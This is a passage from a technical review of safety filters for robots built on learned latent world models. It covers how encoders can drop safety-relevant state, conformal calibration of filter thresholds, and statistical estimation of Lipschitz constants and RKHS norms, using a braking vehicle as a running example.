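The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. But V depends entirely on the encoder, the classifier and the latent dynamics. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution for V would assure safety only in the robot's "representation of the world". If the latent dynamics are wrong, the filter may accept an unsafe action. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) therefore adjusts the filter to prediction errors observed during operation.

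### What latent distance measures

Suppose an encoder maps states A, B and C to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so B is closer to A than C is. If we multiply the first latent coordinate by 10 and rewrite the latent dynamics to match, every prediction is exactly as accurate as before. But B is now at distance 10 from A, while C is still at distance 2, so C is closer.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that such a change can reverse the order of the distances whenever the two directions are linearly independent, and can make the ratio of the distances arbitrarily large. Prediction accuracy therefore cannot show whether latent distance is meaningful. Nor can a Lipschitz constant or length scale measured in latent units, because its value changes with the coordinates.

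In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal in another room through a doorway. Places on opposite sides of the wall can be close together but many steps apart. On 100-step tasks, a standard planner that minimised latent distance succeeded 13.3% of the time. With a learned estimate of the remaining steps instead, it succeeded 73.0% of the time. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, still used distance but measured it along chains of neighbouring training examples. This raised success from 27% to 95% for the farthest goals in a similar two-room task.

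Latent distance can also fail to reflect information that the latent state contains. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, compared latent distances between images with distances between the task-relevant states shown in them. Over five tasks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.52 for a world model trained from scratch and from 0.46 to 0.85 for one built on pretrained image features. Yet simple decoders could recover most of the state from either model.

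These findings are compatible because a coordinate with variance λ contributes 2λ to the average squared distance. If an object's position has a variance of 0.0001 in a latent space with total variance 10, it accounts for 0.001% of the squared distance. A decoder can multiply the coordinate by 100 and read the position easily, but the position will have almost no effect on a method that compares distances.

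These experiments measured success at reaching goals, but the problem also affects safety. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that two scenes can look alike but differ greatly in which actions are possible. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that keeps the robot's latent state sufficiently different from the latent state of an image the user marks as a failure. Similarity between the world model's latent states was often too uninformative for this, so they trained another network to make similarity reflect closeness to failure.

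### Two scenes with one latent state

In the extreme case, the latent distance between two different states is zero. The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to z.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a simulated ball in a maze. Two scenes can have the ball at the same position and velocity, with the planner proposing the same push, but a block in different places. The push is hazardous in the scene where the block stands in the ball's path and safe in the other.

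If the encoder drops the block's position, both scenes have the same latent state z. A filter that computes some function r(z, u) from only z and the action u must therefore make the same decision about the push in both scenes. If it accepts the push, the ball hits the block in the first scene, and if it refuses, it rejects a safe action in the second. No classifier, barrier function or check of prediction errors can solve this if it uses only z and u.

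The researchers generated 600 such pairs of scenes. In a world model trained without safety labels, the median latent distance within a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter built on this model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It refused the push in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116, so it accepted 116 hazards.

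If an encoder maps two states with different safety margins to the same latent state, no Lipschitz constant can bound the difference in margin by latent distance. Leaving tyre temperature out of a kernel has the same effect.

### Missing from the image, or dropped by the encoder

When two true states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state. Engineers need another sensor or a longer history of observations to tell them apart. If the observations differ but the latent states do not, the encoder has dropped the difference, and another encoder could keep it. The block in the maze was visible in the images, so the encoder dropped it.

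Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety constraint that depends on temperature, which an ordinary camera can hardly show. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With an infrared camera added, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

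They then trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter needed only the ordinary camera during operation and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the training did not make it easier to tell from the encoded image whether the wax was currently too hot. The filter also intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with the infrared camera, so the training seems to have helped it learn to lift the pan but not when to do so.

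An encoder can drop visible information because prediction does not require it. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, consider linear systems in which one part of the state grows and another decays. If the decaying part evolves independently of the growing part, an encoder can keep only the decaying part and still predict the next latent state perfectly. They prove that such an encoder can reach the minimum training loss, even with a common penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. A controller that uses only those latent states cannot stabilise the system.

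Their remedy is to also train the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. For a linear system, if the reconstruction is exact and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder must keep every direction that actions can influence within the chosen number of steps. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used this training loss in the maze, but the encoder still dropped the block. This is consistent with the theorem, since no push can move the block.

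### Two margins for a latent certificate

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, examine when a barrier function found in latent space also protects the real system. They use the opposite sign to the barrier functions described earlier, so a latent barrier φ is zero or positive at certified latent states. In the latent model it satisfies

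rate of change of φ ≥ −α · φ

with α > 0. Let γ be the largest gap between the true rate of change of the latent state and the rate the model predicts, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ. In the real system, φ can then fall faster than in the model by at most L·γ:

rate of change of φ ≥ −α · φ − L · γ

When φ falls to −L·γ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. The first margin is therefore L·γ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 per second and α = 0.5 per second, it is 0.2.

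This margin covers errors in the latent dynamics, but not differences in safety within a fiber. Lutkus and colleagues account for these differences by counting a latent state as safe only if its fiber contains no unsafe state, so a single unsafe state excludes every state that shares its latent state.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure the spread instead. For each latent state z, they choose a reference state x_z in its fiber and define the fiber defect

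D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x in the fiber

where h is the true safety margin. The engineers must choose φ so that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every fiber. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·γ/α + D̄)

where D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber.

Suppose an encoder keeps the test vehicle's speed and distance but drops the condition of its tyres, which can allow a deceleration from 7 to 8 m/s². With 8 m/s² as the reference, the fiber defect at 50 km/h is 1.72 m, the difference between the stopping distances at 7 and 8 m/s². If φ is 0.5 m, the true margin can be as low as −1.22 m. The tyres' condition may have no effect on the vehicle's speed or distance until it brakes, so the model's predictions can be perfect up to that point.

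The lower limit on h is negative, so it does not guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the engineers have to move the edge of the certified set from φ = 0 to φ = L·γ/α + D̄ and recheck the barrier condition there. Model error can then lower φ no further than D̄, where every state in the fiber is safe.

This is impossible if the defect is infinite. The researchers give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. They started one run with the cart at rest in the centre and another with it 1.5 m off-centre and moving. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, but the cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and off the other end after 1.8 seconds in the second. The latent model can be exact because the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position. But the cart can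 drift any distance while the latent state stays the same, so no latent certificate exists.

The defect stays finite if the dropped part of the state contracts, as in the converging runs described earlier, the other influences on that part are bounded, and h is Lipschitz within each fiber. The defect can also be finite when the dropped part grows, if h can fall by only a limited amount.

The same study compared 30 encoders trained to make predictions and imitate a controller with 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable. The second group had a higher average model error, 1.29 against 0.96. But its median estimated defect was 0.032, against 0.803 for the first group, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge. The two estimated margins left room for a certified region in 29 of the 30 encoders in the second group, but in none of the 29 in the first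 group that kept the cart on the track. These estimates came from samples, so they can help engineers choose an encoder but cannot certify one. The encoders also received the true state rather than images.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

To calculate the fiber defect, engineers need the true state and the margin function, but robot logs often contain only images, actions and a label of safe or hazard. They also rarely contain two transitions with exactly the same latent state, so they cannot directly show a fiber with mixed labels.

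Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Half of the 100 safe transitions are in cells B, C and D, so the overlap is 50%.

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any logged hazard. It must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe transitions there. If it refuses only those cells, it refuses exactly this share. If it accepted cell B, it would refuse only 20% of the safe transitions, but it would accept one hazard in ten.

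The overlap depends on how fine the cells are. If we split cell B so that its hazard shares a cell with only two safe transitions, the overlap falls to 22%. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. A comparison between encoders is therefore fair only when their cells are similarly fine.

### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

A deployed filter normally uses a classifier rather than cells. The classifier gives each proposed action a score s(z, u), and the filter rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from held-out hazards so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ.

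With n calibration hazards, engineers round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. For n = 598 and δ = 0.02, k is 11. The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below the eleventh-lowest, which puts it among the 11 lowest of all 599 scores. If the new hazard is equally likely to have any rank, the filter accepts it with probability at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. At this δ, engineers need at least 49 calibration hazards for k to be at least 1.

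Each rank is equally likely if the hazards are exchangeable, which means that reordering the calibration hazards and the new one would not change their joint probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The engineers must also fix the encoder and the classifier before using the calibration data.

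The bound holds even for a useless classifier. If its scores were random, the filter would accept about 2% of hazards and about 2% of safe actions. A poor encoder or classifier therefore causes unnecessary refusals but does not raise the limit on accepted hazards.

Kim and colleagues observed this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated two filters to accept at most 12% of spills. Both allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, which is consistent with that limit. With an empty bottle, the filter with a touch sensor allowed the harmless pouring motion in 60% of trials, but the filter with only a camera allowed it in 18%.

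### Where to use the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three designs in the maze. The first trains a classifier on the latent states of an unchanged world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the labels to train a separate encoder for the filter alone. Each encoder received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and each filter used δ = 0.02. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

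| Measure | Classifier only | Labels in world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The overlap figures are for 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions. With 200 groups of latent states, the overlap fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37% (in column order), so the separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap.

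The share of safe actions that the trained filters refused was much smaller than the overlap, because a classifier can distinguish transitions within a cell and the threshold permits some missed hazards. Refusals also depend on more than the information available, since the same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the full true state, more than with the separate encoder. That encoder seems to have put the information in a form the classifier could use more easily.

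The separate encoder's advantage was largest at strict thresholds. At δ = 0.002, its filter refused 28.0% of safe actions, while the other two refused 66.8% and 64.3%. At δ = 0.2, all three refused about 4%.

The researchers then ran the filters with a planner that steered the ball toward a goal. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. In the table, "stopped" means the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

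| Filter | Brake used | Stopped | Goal reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full true state | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Classifier only | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in world model | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first three columns cover the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the last two cover all 150. The separate encoder reached as many goals as the unfiltered planner with far fewer collisions. But it had more collisions than the other two latent filters, which often kept the ball from going anywhere. It also used a different classifier in this test, trained together with the encoder. The comparison covers only one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs, so it does not show that a separate encoder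 is best in general.

### An average over hazards

The calibrated filter on the unchanged world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. Conformal calibration allows this because it limits only the average acceptance rate over the distribution of hazards. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. Smoothness is one such assumption, if it holds under a distance that reflects safety.

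The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 598 hazards and the eleventh-lowest score as the threshold, about 35% of calibration sets would produce a filter that accepts more than 2% of new hazards. Using the fifth-lowest score would reduce that share to less than 1%, but the filter would refuse more often.

The 2% limit also applies to each decision separately, so if a planner proposes ten hazards in one run, the limit on the chance of accepting at least one of them is 20%.

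In the maze, even the 2% limit did not strictly apply to the planner's actions, because the calibration hazards came from random actions. The planner chose its actions to reach a goal, so its hazards might be of a different kind. The guarantee also does not cover the decisions of Agrawal and colleagues' filter, because they calibrated the threshold for their similarity measure but applied it to the safety value V, which reinforcement learning only approximates.

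## How can the smoothness assumption be tested before use?

Every way of extending a safety result to nearby states needs a number that limits how fast a function changes, such as a Lipschitz constant, a length scale or a norm ceiling. Before the system goes into use, engineers can use data to check whether this number is wrong, but they cannot confirm that it is right without a further assumption.

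### What a finite number of tests can rule out

Suppose engineers test the vehicle at every 0.1 km/h between 40 and 60 km/h, and it always stops at least 0.5 m short of the barrier. All 201 results are still consistent with a margin that drops to −3 m and recovers within a band 0.02 km/h wide between two tests. Such a spike has a slope of at least 350 m per km/h. If the Lipschitz constant really is 2 m per km/h, the spike is impossible because the margin cannot fall below 0.4 m between tests, but the test results alone cannot show that the constant is that small.

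*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant elsewhere, and proposes using an average slope instead. An average slope suits learning problems in which rare regions hardly affect the average error, but a vehicle can crash in a rare region.

A smoothness assumption is much easier to refute than to confirm. If two exact tests at speeds 0.1 km/h apart give margins that differ by 0.3 m, the Lipschitz constant is at least 3 m per km/h, so an assumed constant of 2 m per km/h is too low.

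For noisy measurements, Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, turns this into a statistical test. The engineers repeat the measurement several times at each state xᵢ. They then score any candidate function φ by its distance from the averages:

Σᵢ √nᵢ · |φ(xᵢ) − μ̂ᵢ| / σ̂ᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of repeats, μ̂ᵢ their average and σ̂ᵢ their standard deviation. If the noise is Gaussian, the score of the true function has a known distribution, so the engineers can choose a cutoff that this score has, say, only a 5% chance of exceeding. They then find the smallest Lipschitz constant for which some function scores below the cutoff. With 95% confidence, the true constant is at least that large, so they must reject any smaller constant they had assumed.

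Despite the paper's title, this estimate is a lower limit on the true constant, and Keslin states that no upper limit can be estimated while some states remain unsampled. Keslin suggests lowering the cutoff so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often. But a lower cutoff only forces the candidate functions to follow the noise more closely, so the extra slope comes from the noise and provides no information about unsampled states.

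To conclude anything about those states, engineers need an assumption that the test data cannot confirm:

| Method | What it estimates | What engineers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Variogram | Correlation at each distance | The function varies in the same way throughout the region |
| Coverage check | How often the error band holds | New states come from the same distribution as the held-out ones |
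| Extreme slopes | Lipschitz constant | The steepest slopes follow a particular type of distribution |
| Slopes on a grid | Lipschitz constant | A known limit on the second derivatives |
| Norm extrapolation | RKHS norm | The norm keeps growing on finer grids as it did on coarser ones |
| Random functions | RKHS norm | The true norm is like the norms of randomly generated functions |

### Measuring correlation with a variogram

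Geostatisticians use the variogram to describe how quickly a quantity such as ore content changes with distance. It is half the mean squared difference between values a distance r apart:

γ(r) = ½ · mean of (f(x) − f(x′))² over pairs with |x − x′| = r

A function is stationary if its mean, its variance s² and its correlation at a given distance are the same everywhere. In that case

γ(r) = s² · (1 − ρ(r))

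which is half the square of the kernel distance. Engineers can therefore calculate a correlation from measured values and compare it with the one their kernel assumes.

The vehicle's margin is not stationary because it falls steadily as speed rises, so the engineers first subtract the braking formula and work with the remainder. Suppose the remainders at six speeds 1 km/h apart are 3, 5, 1, −3, −5 and −1 cm. Their mean is zero and their variance is 11.7 cm². The differences between neighbours are 2, −4, −4, −2 and 4 cm. Their mean square is 11.2 cm², so γ is half of that, 5.6 cm², and the correlation between neighbours is 1 − 5.6/11.7 = 0.52. For a squared exponential kernel, this gives a length scale of 0.87 km/h. A length scale of 10 km/h would give a γ of only 0.06 cm², which is clearly inconsistent with these data.

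Measurement noise adds its variance to both γ and s². If the noise in this example has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the engineers must subtract 4 cm² from each, which raises the correlation to 0.79 and the length scale to 1.46 km/h. Five pairs are also far too few for a reliable estimate.

More fundamentally, the kernel describes how margins vary across possible vehicles, but the engineers have only one vehicle. The variogram replaces the average over vehicles with an average over speeds, which is valid only if the function varies the same way at all speeds. Suppose the remainder has a length scale of 10 km/h over 95% of the range and 0.5 km/h over the other 5%, with the same variance throughout. The engineers would calculate a single length scale of about 3.2 km/h from pairs of speeds 1 km/h apart. That is unnecessarily short for most of the range and about six times too long where the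 vehicle is least predictable.

### Checking error bands on held-out data

Engineers can also test the error band directly. They fit the model to part of the data, calculate the band at the remaining states and count how often the measured values fall inside. If a 95% band contains only 70% of them, the kernel, the length scale or the noise level is wrong.

A good result is harder to interpret because coverage is an average, which can hide failures in a small group of states. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out states are on dry asphalt and 50 are on ice. The band contains the measured value at 931 of the dry states and 20 of the icy ones. Overall coverage is 95.1%, as intended, but the band misses the measured value at 60% of the icy states. An average over functions can hide failures in the same way, as in the β = 2 experiment from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

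Engineers can calculate coverage separately for each region, but they need enough data in every region. To show with 95% confidence that the band fails at fewer than 1% of states in a region, they need 299 independent held-out states there with no failures. They also have to know which regions to separate. If nobody recorded the road surface, they can't calculate coverage for icy states separately from the overall average.

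The band's purpose determines what counts as a pass. A 95% band for individual states should miss about one state in twenty. But the error bounds behind the safety certificates are supposed to hold at all states at once with a set probability, such as 99%, so even one miss that measurement noise cannot explain is strong evidence that an assumption is false.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from the steepest slopes

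The simplest estimate of a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two samples. If the samples are noise-free, this estimate cannot exceed the true constant. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces most later estimators to a 1973 proposal by Roman Strongin, who multiplied the steepest slope by a safety factor.

Noise can make the estimate far too high when samples are close together. Suppose the margin falls by 0.4 m per km/h and each measurement can be off by up to 5 cm. Two tests 0.1 km/h apart should differ by 4 cm but may differ by 14 cm, which gives a slope of 1.4. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the largest measurement error from the difference, which brings the slope back to 0.4. The paper also gives a sample size meant to ensure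 that the estimate is close to the true constant. But the formula for it, which also produced DryVR's 691 samples, limits how many pairs have a steeper slope, not how steep those slopes are.

Knuth and colleagues, whose planner keeps a robot close to its training data, estimate how far the true constant lies above the observed slopes. The braking formula shows why this can work. At a constant deceleration a, the slope between the stopping distances from speeds v and v′ is (v + v′)/2a. For speeds between 40 and 60 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the slope approaches its maximum of 0.579 m per km/h only when both speeds are close to 60. The steepest slope among ten random pairs is typically about 0.543, and among 1,000 pairs about 0.575. The true constant is the upper limit of these maxima, and it can be estimated from how they are distributed.

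Knuth and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs and record the steepest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima. The probability that a maximum is below s is exp(−((γ − s)/α)^β) for s < γ, so γ is the upper end of the distribution and serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and reject it if the p-value is below 0.05.
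5. Add 1.96 times the standard error of γ, so that the result is high enough with 97.5% probability.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. As the batches grow, the distribution of their maxima can approach only three types, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper bound.

The table shows their estimates for the Lipschitz constant of the model's error.

| System | Samples used | Fitted γ | Amount added | p-value |
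|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

All four fits passed, but that does not prove the constants valid. A p-value of 0.56 means that if the maxima came from the fitted distribution, 56% of such data sets would fit it at least as badly. It is not the probability that the distribution is correct. The standard test also assumes that the distribution was chosen without using the data, so the p-values come out too high if engineers fit the distribution to the same maxima and don't correct for doing so.

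The test also cannot detect a spike that no sample has hit. If the engineers draw 1,000 random speeds between 40 and 60 km/h, there is a 37% chance that all of them miss the narrow band in which the software fault described earlier releases the brakes. The fit then passes with an estimate close to 0.58 m per km/h, although the true constant is hundreds of times higher or does not exist.

Even without a spike, the 97.5% is exact only as batch size approaches infinity, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge, but larger batches leave fewer maxima to fit. The 275 samples for the robot arm form at most 137 pairs with no sample in common, enough for 13 batches of ten pairs.

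If the estimates of the planner's three constants are independent, the probability that all three are valid is about 93% (0.975³ = 0.927). Without independence, it is still at least 92.5%, because each estimate has a 2.5% chance of failing and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, 7.5%. Two of the constants describe the learned network, whose weights are known, so an algorithm could in principle calculate guaranteed upper bounds for them. However, Knuth and colleagues report that a method with tight bounds could not handle networks of the size they used. The constant for the model's error would still have to be estimated statistically, because the true dynamics are unknown.

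Strong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a known Lipschitz constant because many methods exist for estimating it. But if engineers estimate the constant, the triangulation method's deterministic guarantee is only as reliable as their estimate.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, determine how hard the problem is when the function's slope cannot change too abruptly. Suppose that no second partial derivative exceeds K, and that the region is a cube with side M and d dimensions. To guarantee an error below ε for every such function, any method needs at least

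n ≥ ( MK / 20ε )^d

noise-free samples, according to the version of the theorem in Huang's thesis for ordinary distance. The product MK limits how much the slope can change across the region. For an error of 1% of MK, the formula gives 25 samples with two inputs, 15,625 with six and 244 million with twelve. The quadrotor has 12 inputs, and Knuth and colleagues used a million samples.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) explains why a Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate from samples. In the worst case, the function is steepest at a single state, and a good estimate requires two samples close to that state, on opposite sides of it along the steepest direction. With many inputs, random samples rarely include such a pair.

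Huang and colleagues also propose an estimator whose sample requirement is within a constant factor of this lower limit. It divides the region into cells, fits a line or plane to the samples in each cell, and takes the steepest slope as its estimate. Fitting many samples together averages out noise. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. In their experiments, estimators based on pairs needed slightly fewer samples for the same accuracy but more computing time.

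If engineers know K, they can calculate a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rather than only estimate it. Suppose the function has one input and the tests are exact and spaced a distance s apart. The slope between two neighbouring tests equals the function's derivative somewhere between them, and elsewhere in that interval the derivative differs from this slope by at most K·s. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the steepest slope between neighbours plus K·s. For the braking formula between 40 and 60 km/h, K is just under 0.01 m per (km/h)². Tests 1 km/h apart give a steepest slope of 0.574, so the bound is 0.584, slightly above the true constant of 0.579.

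This excludes spikes only because K excludes them. The software fault would violate any reasonable K. To check K from data in the same way, the engineers would need a limit on the third derivative.

### Estimating the RKHS norm

The norm ceiling B has the same problem, because the norm of the kernel interpolant cannot exceed that of the true function. For the single test with a margin of 0.5 m, the interpolant has a norm of 0.5. The curve constructed earlier passes the same test but overruns at a nearby speed, and it has a norm of 2.

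*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions one practical way to set a ceiling, which is to multiply the interpolant's norm by a safety factor. In the vehicle example, the factor would have to be at least 4, but the single test does not show this.

Wenzel and colleagues instead study how the interpolant's norm grows as the grid of samples becomes finer. They use the identity

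‖f‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖f − μ‖²

where f is the true function and μ the interpolant. Engineers can calculate the first term on the right, and the second is what is still missing. Wenzel and colleagues prove that if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the missing part shrinks at least as fast as a power of the fill distance h. They therefore fit the formula

‖μ‖² ≈ c − a·h^b

to a series of grids and take √c as the norm. For example, if the squared norm is 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 at fill distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, each halving of h halves the distance to 4. The estimated norm is therefore 2.

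A more cautious version uses a sequence of grids, each containing the previous one. It measures how much the interpolant changes from one grid to the next, fits the rate at which these changes shrink, and uses that rate to estimate the sum of all later changes. The table compares both estimates with the true norm of sin(2πx) for x between −1 and 1.

| Kernel | Extrapolated norm | Cautious estimate | True norm |
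|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| Matérn, smoothness 3/2 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| Matérn, smoothness 5/2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

Across the 16 cases with a known finite norm, the extrapolated norm was within about 0.1% of the true one and the cautious estimate within 0.6%. Wenzel and colleagues write that the cautious estimate was always an upper bound, but in their table it is 0.0016% too low for the exponential kernel. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the method does not guarantee an upper bound. The test was also easy, with up to 513 noise-free samples of simple functions on a short interval.

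They also estimated the norm of a control law for a simulated chemical reactor, obtaining 45.96. With this norm, the error bound for an interpolant through 50 random points held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. This only weakly supports the estimate, because they checked the looser form of the bound, which can hold even if the estimated norm is too low.

The method can also show that the norm has no finite upper bound. If the true function lies outside the RKHS, for example because it has a kink, the interpolant's norm keeps growing as the grid gets finer. But a very small kink may have no visible effect until the grid is finer than any the engineers can practically use.

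The theorem concerns the limit of ever finer grids, and Wenzel and colleagues call its use with finitely many samples heuristic to some extent. A spike narrower than the finest grid spacing would not disturb the growth pattern. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel and needs dense grids, which are practical only with few inputs. Finally, it must be possible to evaluate the function safely and without noise. The reactor's control law meets this last condition because a computer can calculate it for any state, but a real vehicle does not because the grid would include speeds at which it hits the barrier.

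### Comparing the true function with random ones

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from a few noisy measurements while exploring. They generate random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, so its norm is easy to calculate. The measurements determine the first weights, and the remaining weights and centres are random.

The method then sorts the norms, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining one as the ceiling. With 130 random functions, for example, discarding one still gives 99% confidence that the ceiling is high enough with a probability of at least 95%. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only raise the ceiling, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

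The guarantee depends on the true norm and the random norms being independent draws from the same distribution. Engineers set that distribution by choosing the number of bumps and the range of the random weights. A narrower range gives the random functions smaller norms and lowers the ceiling, even though the vehicle has not changed. The assumption also treats the true function as random, which the frequentist bound was designed to avoid. Tokmak and colleagues used the method to tune controllers in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum, but a safe run on the pendulum does not confirm the ceiling because the pendulum's true norm is unknown.

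### Testing where testing is not yet safe

All these estimates apply only to the region the samples came from, but in safe exploration engineers need the constant for states they have not yet reached, which is the circularity mentioned earlier.

The estimate can be too low even when nothing unusual happens. Between 30 and 50 km/h, the braking margin falls by at most 0.48 m per km/h. If the engineers add 10% to be careful, they get 0.53, which is valid only up to 55 km/h. At 100 km/h, the margin falls by 0.96 m per km/h. Yang and colleagues recommend the extreme-value method for their safe exploration algorithm, using pairs from an existing data set. If those data come only from the zone already known to be safe, the estimate may not hold for the pairs outside it that the algorithm has to assess.

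With a limit K on the second derivative, engineers can certify speeds slightly beyond the tested range. Suppose that at 50 km/h the margin is falling by 0.48 m per km/h, and K is 0.01. At r km/h above 50, the margin has fallen by at most 0.48r + 0.005r² metres, so if it was 0.5 m at 50 km/h, the engineers can certify another 1.03 km/h. But their data cannot establish that K holds in the untested range, which this calculation requires.

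Engineers can often avoid the circularity by making failure harmless. For the vehicle, they can replace the barrier with a painted line on an empty runway and measure how far the vehicle overruns it. They can then test every speed, including unsafe ones, as long as the brakes behave the same on the runway as in front of the barrier. For a drone that loses control near the ground, a similar test at high altitude would miss the effect of the ground on the airflow. Engineers can also test every state safely in a simulator, but a constant estimated there describes the simulator and may not hold for the real system. If the simulator's designers modelled the tyres as always gripping, no number of simulated runs will reveal the speed at which the wheels lock.

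### Samples from one run are not independent

Knuth and colleagues' Lipschitz estimate and the coverage calculation above both require independent samples. Robot logs, however, usually consist of long runs in which each measurement resembles the one before. If the errors of successive measurements have a correlation of 0.98, and the correlation fades steadily as measurements get further apart, 1,000 measurements determine an average about as well as ten independent ones. A coverage of 95% calculated from those 1,000 measurements would then be based on the equivalent of about ten independent observations.

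Splitting such a log at random makes the problem worse. At 100 measurements per second, a vehicle braking at 8 m/s² slows by only 0.29 km/h between measurements. Most held-out moments therefore have training data from the same run just before or after them. The check then measures how well the model fills gaps of a few hundredths of a second, not how well it predicts a new run. Engineers can avoid this by holding out whole runs.

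Long runs also leave some directions untested. During braking, the brakes heat up as speed falls, so the log tends to pair high speeds with cool brakes and low speeds with hot ones. Few pairs of samples differ only in brake temperature, so the steepest slope in the data may be a poor guide to its effect.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that both probabilistic sampling guarantees and those based on Lipschitz constants require engineers to restart the system repeatedly. In a simulator, this uses only computing time. On a test track, 691 independent samples could require 691 runs, which would take about 115 hours at ten minutes each.

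Even separate runs may share conditions that will vary in use. Twenty runs with one set of tyres on a dry afternoon may cover twenty starting speeds, but they cover only one road surface. When engineers estimate how the margin varies between surfaces, their sample size is the number of surfaces tested.

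## How can it be tested while the system runs?

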